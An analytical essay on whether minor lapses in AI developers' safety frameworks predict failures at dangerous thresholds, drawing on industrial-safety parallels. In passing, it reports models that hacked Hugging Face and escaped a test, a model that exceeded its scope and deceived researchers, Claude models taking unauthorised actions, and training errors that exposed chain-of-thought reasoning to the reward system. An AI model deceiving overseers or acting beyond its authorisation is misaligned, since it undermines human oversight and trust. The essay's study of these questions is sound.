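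| 10% | 0 | Skip the step and admit it |
| 50% | 5 | Keep the step |

When discovery is unlikely, hiding a lapse costs the company only 2 on average. A penalty above 2 for admitting the lapse encourages silence, and a penalty below 2 is too low to stop a company that saves 3 by skipping the step, so outsiders can't get both honesty and deterrence. When the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, hiding costs 10 on average, and a penalty of 5 for an admitted lapse is enough to make the company keep the step.

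How strictly critics should treat lapses that developers admit depends partly on whether outsiders would have found out anyway. Critics could be fairly strict without driving developers into silence if there were regular outside audits and protection for staff who report breaches. Otherwise, they have to be more lenient than they would like. California's claim that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents suggests that detection is still poor, although many of those incidents may not have breached OpenAI's framework.

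There is little to deter when a lapse was an honest mistake that saved the company nothing, and outsiders mainly need to hear about it. They can reasonably go easy on a developer that reports such a lapse promptly, before anyone asks, and in enough detail for others to check how serious it was. Anthropic's 2024 list partly met this standard, since the company disclosed the lapses itself but left out the figures needed to check the elicitation gaps. A developer that admits the same lapse a second time has a weaker claim to leniency, because it knew about the problem and had a chance to fix it.

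## Whether small lapses predict failures at dangerous thresholds

The critic who examined the timing of Anthropic's risk discussion for Mythos Preview cared about it mainly as a sign of whether the company could follow a checklist. The critic argued that getting easy things right predicts getting hard things right. The people who supervise more powerful models will be under at least as much time pressure and will face much harder judgements than whether a release counts as public.

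The claim that small lapses predict failures at dangerous thresholds could in principle be tested. If it is true, developers that miss more minor steps should also be more likely to commit a substantive breach when a model becomes dangerous. The calculations about credibility don't test it, because they start from the assumption that careless developers do worse at demanding steps.

### Why a small lapse might be a warning

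One reason small lapses might predict serious failures is that weak organisation can cause both. A company may miss a deadline because nobody was responsible for it, or because the staff who knew about it had left, and it could miss something more important for the same reasons. If so, making the company file its next report on time would not fix the underlying problem.

Small lapses may also predict serious failures because people get used to them. The best-known account of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had suffered heat damage on several earlier shuttle flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, and engineers came to regard a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

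Vaughan found that NASA staff had mostly followed their rules before the Challenger disaster, although people often cite it as a lesson about breaking rules. Staff assessed the O-ring damage in formal reviews and accepted it. An AI developer that loosened its framework after every lapse could drift just as far from its original standards without ever committing a breach.

A third explanation is commercial pressure, which grows with the stakes. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who fund enormous training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing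 ahead".

Companies have the least commercial reason to skip minor safety steps, so a company may complete all of them and still skip a very expensive one. A missed minor step helps predict a more serious failure mainly when a launch caused it, because a company that gives in to light pressure will probably give in to heavy pressure too.

| Explanation | Pattern one would expect | Would enforcing minor steps help? |
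|---|---|---|
| Weak organisation | Lapses in many unrelated steps, at a fairly steady rate | Only if the company also fixes the cause |
| Loosening habits | Lapses of one kind that grow larger or more frequent | Yes |
| Commercial pressure | Lapses around launches, worst when most is at stake | Not much |

The main argument against treating small lapses as a predictor of serious failures is that people take more care when the danger is plain. A driver who speeds slightly on an empty motorway may slow down a lot on ice. Anthropic's extra 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is an example of this extra care. A company with few specialists might even miss minor steps because they are busy with a serious danger.

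This argument works only if the company can see the danger in time. A driver can see ice, but an AI developer often needs a good test to discover that a model has become dangerous, and it may have skipped that test.

### Anthropic's training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning try to hide it from the system that assigns rewards in training.

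*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 per cent of its training episodes. The same error had already affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

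By then, Anthropic had found a different and much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood Research estimated that noticing the larger error when it affected the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught such errors fairly reliably before training. It suggested that somebody could have read 100 random samples of what the reward system received. If 8 per cent of samples were faulty, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error about 99 times in 100.

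The check would have been a little harder than this suggests. The person reading the samples would have to know that exposed reasoning was a fault. There may also be no representative samples to read before the first model is trained.

Weak organisation is the most natural explanation. Redwood Research guessed, in what it called wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. When staff found the small error, the larger one was already present in the same model. The small error was still a warning of sorts, because a thorough search for similar faults might have uncovered the larger one before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

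Redwood Research did not regard these incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's risk reports relied little on the written reasoning being trustworthy, so protecting it was not a top priority, and Redwood believed the company tried harder with the more central parts of its safety plan. This is close to the argument that people take care where it matters. The incidents were also training accidents rather than skipped steps that Anthropic's framework required, so they are evidence about the company's competence more than about its willingness to follow rules.

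Redwood Research was more worried about the future, when errors of this kind will become more likely as companies work faster and hand more of their development work to AI systems. Such errors can corrupt the measurements a company would use to decide whether to stop. Redwood wanted Anthropic to improve its processes while mistakes still led mainly to embarrassment.

The post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. But OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, so the company's success at one delicate task did not show that it could handle a different one.

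### Minor injuries and deaths at work

Safety engineers have argued about this question for almost a century. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that out of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. These numbers became known as Heinrich's triangle, which is drawn with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

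Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his ratio. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), by Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, tested the idea behind it using thirteen years of government data on more than 25,000 American mining sites. It found that a site's less serious incidents helped predict whether it would have a fatal one.

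Yorio and Moore's study is the best evidence from industry for the critic's view, but it examined incidents, in which something had already gone wrong, rather than late reports. A study of late reports at the same mines might have found no connection with deaths. Mines also have enough deaths for statisticians to study, whereas AI frameworks address events that have not yet happened.

National figures suggest that the connection between minor injuries and deaths at work is fairly weak. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 36 per cent between 2006 and 2018, from 4.4 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. Deaths at work fell only 17 per cent, from 4.2 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of the difference may come from employers reporting fewer minor injuries, but a company can evidently cut its minor injuries a great deal without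 cutting deaths by as large a share.

### BP's injury record

The oil company BP made this mistake before an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and found that the refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average, even though three workers died there that year.

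An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reviewed safety at BP's five American refineries and published its report in January 2007. The report distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and similar injuries, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. Staff can wear gloves and hold handrails consistently while alarms and pressure valves deteriorate. BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

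A defender of AI developers could cite BP's refinery disaster to argue that performance on minor safety steps is a poor predictor of major failures. BP did well on the small things it measured before the disaster. By the same reasoning, a developer could miss some small things and still be quite safe, but one refinery is too little evidence to establish that.

But other small lapses were warning signs of the explosion, which began when operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The Chemical Safety Board found that in most of the unit's startups over the previous five years, operators had also let the liquid rise above the range the tower's gauge could measure. None of those startups had ended in disaster. The Baker panel found a tolerance of serious departures from safe operating practice at all five refineries.

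The overfilled towers were small versions of the disaster, unlike the cuts and falls. Heinrich had also written about similar accidents, which managers who used his triangle often forgot. A late evaluation may therefore predict another late evaluation at a worse moment reasonably well, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the company can stop a model from escaping.

### Restaurant inspections and product recalls

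Restaurant inspections are a closer parallel to AI frameworks, because inspectors mark restaurants down for breaking rules whether or not anybody falls ill. Researchers have examined in several studies whether a restaurant's score predicts food poisoning outbreaks.

| Place | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle and King County | 28 restaurants with outbreaks and 56 without | Average scores of 83.8 and 90.9 |
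| Miami-Dade County | 51 restaurants with outbreaks and 76 without | No difference in critical violations overall |
| Tennessee | 167,574 inspections over about seven years | No difference in average scores |

In the Seattle study, Kathleen Irwin and colleagues (1989) found that restaurants with poor inspection scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak, and those that broke the rules on food temperature were ten times as likely. In Miami, Miguel Cruz and colleagues (2001) found that signs of vermin were the only violation they examined that was more common in restaurants with outbreaks.

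In the Tennessee study, Timothy Jones and colleagues (2004) found a possible reason for the weak results. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score depended heavily on who inspected it. A total score also combines faults that can make people ill with faults that cannot, which may be why a specific fault such as warm food predicted outbreaks better.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, found a similar problem in American medical-device factories. The risk of a later recall was 21 per cent higher when a government investigator inspected the same plant a second time, and 57 per cent higher the third time. Investigators may notice less in a place they know, or plants may learn what that investigator looks for. Either explanation would be a warning for AI developers, who generally inspect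 themselves.

Even a good predictor produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 clean restaurants has an outbreak in a year, and five in 1,000 dirty ones do. The dirty restaurants are five times as likely to have an outbreak, but 995 out of 1,000 still won't have one. An outsider who expected every careless AI developer to cause a catastrophe would be wrong about most of them, though closer supervision could still be worthwhile if the catastrophe were bad enough.

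### How cheating grows

*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues, reports the most direct test of whether small wrongs lead to larger ones. In each of its four studies, participants could cheat over several rounds. In one version, pay per problem rose from 25 cents to a dollar to $2.50, and participants could lie about how many they had solved. People whose pay rose gradually cheated more at the end than people whose pay jumped suddenly to the highest rate.

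The researchers found that people who cheated a little had begun to justify it to themselves, which made further cheating easier. People cheated less when the researchers first encouraged them to focus on avoiding mistakes and losses.

The stakes also rise gradually for AI developers, since each model is usually somewhat more capable and valuable than the last. If companies behave like these participants, excusing a harmless lapse could give staff a justification to reuse when the danger is greater.

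But the participants were individuals lying for small sums, and most missed steps at AI companies are probably not lies. Colleagues, lawyers and journalists may also object to a company's lapses. The experiments varied how quickly the temptation grew, but did not compare people who had committed a small wrong with people prevented from committing one. They make it plausible that habits loosen, but don't show how common this is in companies.

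### xAI's limit on lying

xAI fits the critic's prediction best of all the leading developers. It promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and in February 2025 it released a draft that was largely placeholders. By Gallagher's account, the fuller version appeared in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that exceeded the new framework's 50 per cent limit on a test of lying.

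xAI gave two reasons in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The model had weaker abilities that could be put to harmful use than Grok 4, an earlier xAI model, so the company judged the overall risk to be low. The company also did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so it did not think the result was a serious concern for the time being.

The Midas Project objected that a loss of control is, if anything, more likely with a model that codes on its own. The objection is good because a coding model that lies about what it has done can mislead the people supervising it. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. xAI (2025) introduced its thresholds as ones that it "may utilize", which might excuse the company on a lenient reading, but also means that the thresholds hardly limited it.

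A minor lapse came before a more serious one, but habit probably doesn't explain this, since a week is too short for standards to slip gradually. More likely, xAI had never given the framework much weight, which would explain both the late publication and the broken limit.

The case is still weak evidence about dangerous thresholds. The limit on lying measured danger only indirectly, and if xAI was right about the model's abilities, Grok Code Fast 1 was not especially dangerous. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on the same test. That score doesn't show whether the company had begun to respect its limit or had learned how to get just below it.

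### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the two developers that critics had most often accused of procedural lapses also held back models. These decisions, some of them expensive, are the main evidence against the critics' prediction.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face hack and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Not clear |
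| OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August | It could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack ability | Yes |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model fell short in safety tests | Not clear |
| Anthropic paused some training and cyber tests | Three incidents involving its own models | Not clear |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model in November | To meet a higher standard of safety | Apparently not |

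The August slowdown is the clearest case of a developer following its framework at a dangerous threshold. After announcing that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, OpenAI paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

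By then, OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned run. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many tasks involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August.

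OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached "Critical" and judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model that month, so the whole delay lasted weeks. The framework asks a company to hold a model back until it has an argument for releasing it, though a sceptic could say that OpenAI did no more than that.

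OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been due to launch in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. It had exceeded its authorised scope and had tried to deceive researchers in tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision itself.

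In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the halt, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions. Without that oversight, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short, or whether an equally bad one has ever been released.

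Anthropic's decisions were similar in some ways. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own evaluations, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

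On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had caused the decision. Amodei called the delay "substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one advanced model while testing it further. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had paused general releases because its classifiers, programs that detect attempted misuse, were not good enough.

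### What the pauses say about earlier lapses

At first glance, these decisions count against the critic, because both companies seem to have been more careful with their models than with their paperwork. Anthropic may have published its discussion of Mythos Preview too late, and OpenAI left risk tiers out of three system cards, but neither company simply pressed ahead when its models looked dangerous.

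The timing of the pauses weakens this conclusion. Most of them followed alarming events, when the danger was already plain. OpenAI acted after its models had attacked another company, and Anthropic suspended some training after its own incidents. A framework is supposed to make a developer act before such events. The slowdown over Astra was preventive in this sense, since Astra had taken no part in the attack, but OpenAI was much more alert by then than it would have been a month earlier.

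It is also hard to know how much the decisions cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the November delay. One day's trading is poor evidence, especially since there were rumours the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But Hermle and Leicht would have predicted that the delay would frighten investors, and it plainly did not. If restraint can please investors, it is an easier test of a company's character than it appears.

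Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. This seems a fair description of both companies.

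Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the summer's slowdowns a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. The distinction matters for the critic's claim because pausing by choice shows that a company can be cautious, but not that it will stop when a rule requires it.

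OpenAI's record also includes a possible example of a small lapse that did predict a failure. The dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February was followed by the Hugging Face hack in July. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. It later said, based on tests it ran after the hack, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

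Both the disputed breach and the hack therefore involved weak protection against a model that misbehaves inside the company. As at Texas City, the earlier lapse resembled the later failure, but people looking back from a failure can nearly always find an earlier lapse that resembles it. The two incidents also involved different models, and the safeguards in dispute in February might not have applied to the test from which the models escaped.

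### The data that would settle the question

The public record covers only a few developers, and critics have accused nearly all the leading ones of some lapse. Without a comparison group of companies that completed every step, nobody can tell whether lapses made the other companies do worse.

Even a perfect correlation between small lapses and later failures would be weak evidence if it came from only a few developers. Suppose researchers ranked six developers by how many minor steps they missed, and the three worst later failed at a dangerous threshold while the three best did not. If lapses and failures were unrelated, three failures would still fall on those three developers one time in twenty. With four developers and two failures, the same pattern would occur one time in six.

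Detecting a less perfect pattern would require many more cases. If careless developers failed at 30 per cent of costly decisions and careful ones at 10 per cent, researchers would need about 62 decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The number needed in practice would be higher, because decisions by the same company resemble one another. The companies made about five such decisions in public in 2026, and they chose which ones to announce.

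It would be reckless to wait for 124 decisions about dangerous models to learn whether small lapses predict failures. Researchers could instead study less serious events, as Yorio and Moore did with mines. A large developer probably completes hundreds of required steps a year and may also have dozens of incidents in which a model does something unauthorised but causes little harm. California claims that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents during testing, so there may already be enough to analyse.

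A useful data set would record when each safety step was due and when staff finished it, including steps they completed on time. It would also record the type of step, why it was late and whether a launch was close. Researchers would need the same information about high-stakes decisions, including those in which the company considered holding a model back but released it anyway. They would have to define the categories before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise they could too easily find a matching lapse after every failure.

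Researchers could use such records to tell the explanations apart. If weak organisation is to blame, late safety procedures in one team should coincide with faults in unrelated work. If habits are loosening, delays in the same step should get longer from one model to the next. If commercial pressure is the cause, lapses should cluster in the weeks before a launch.

Outsiders may soon be able to collect some of this. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If evaluators at several companies agreed on common definitions and could publish the totals, they could begin to compare lapses with incidents within a year or so. They would have to keep some of their measures secret, because a company that knew it was being judged on whether its reports were on time could submit them on time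 and change nothing else, much as BP improved its injury rate.
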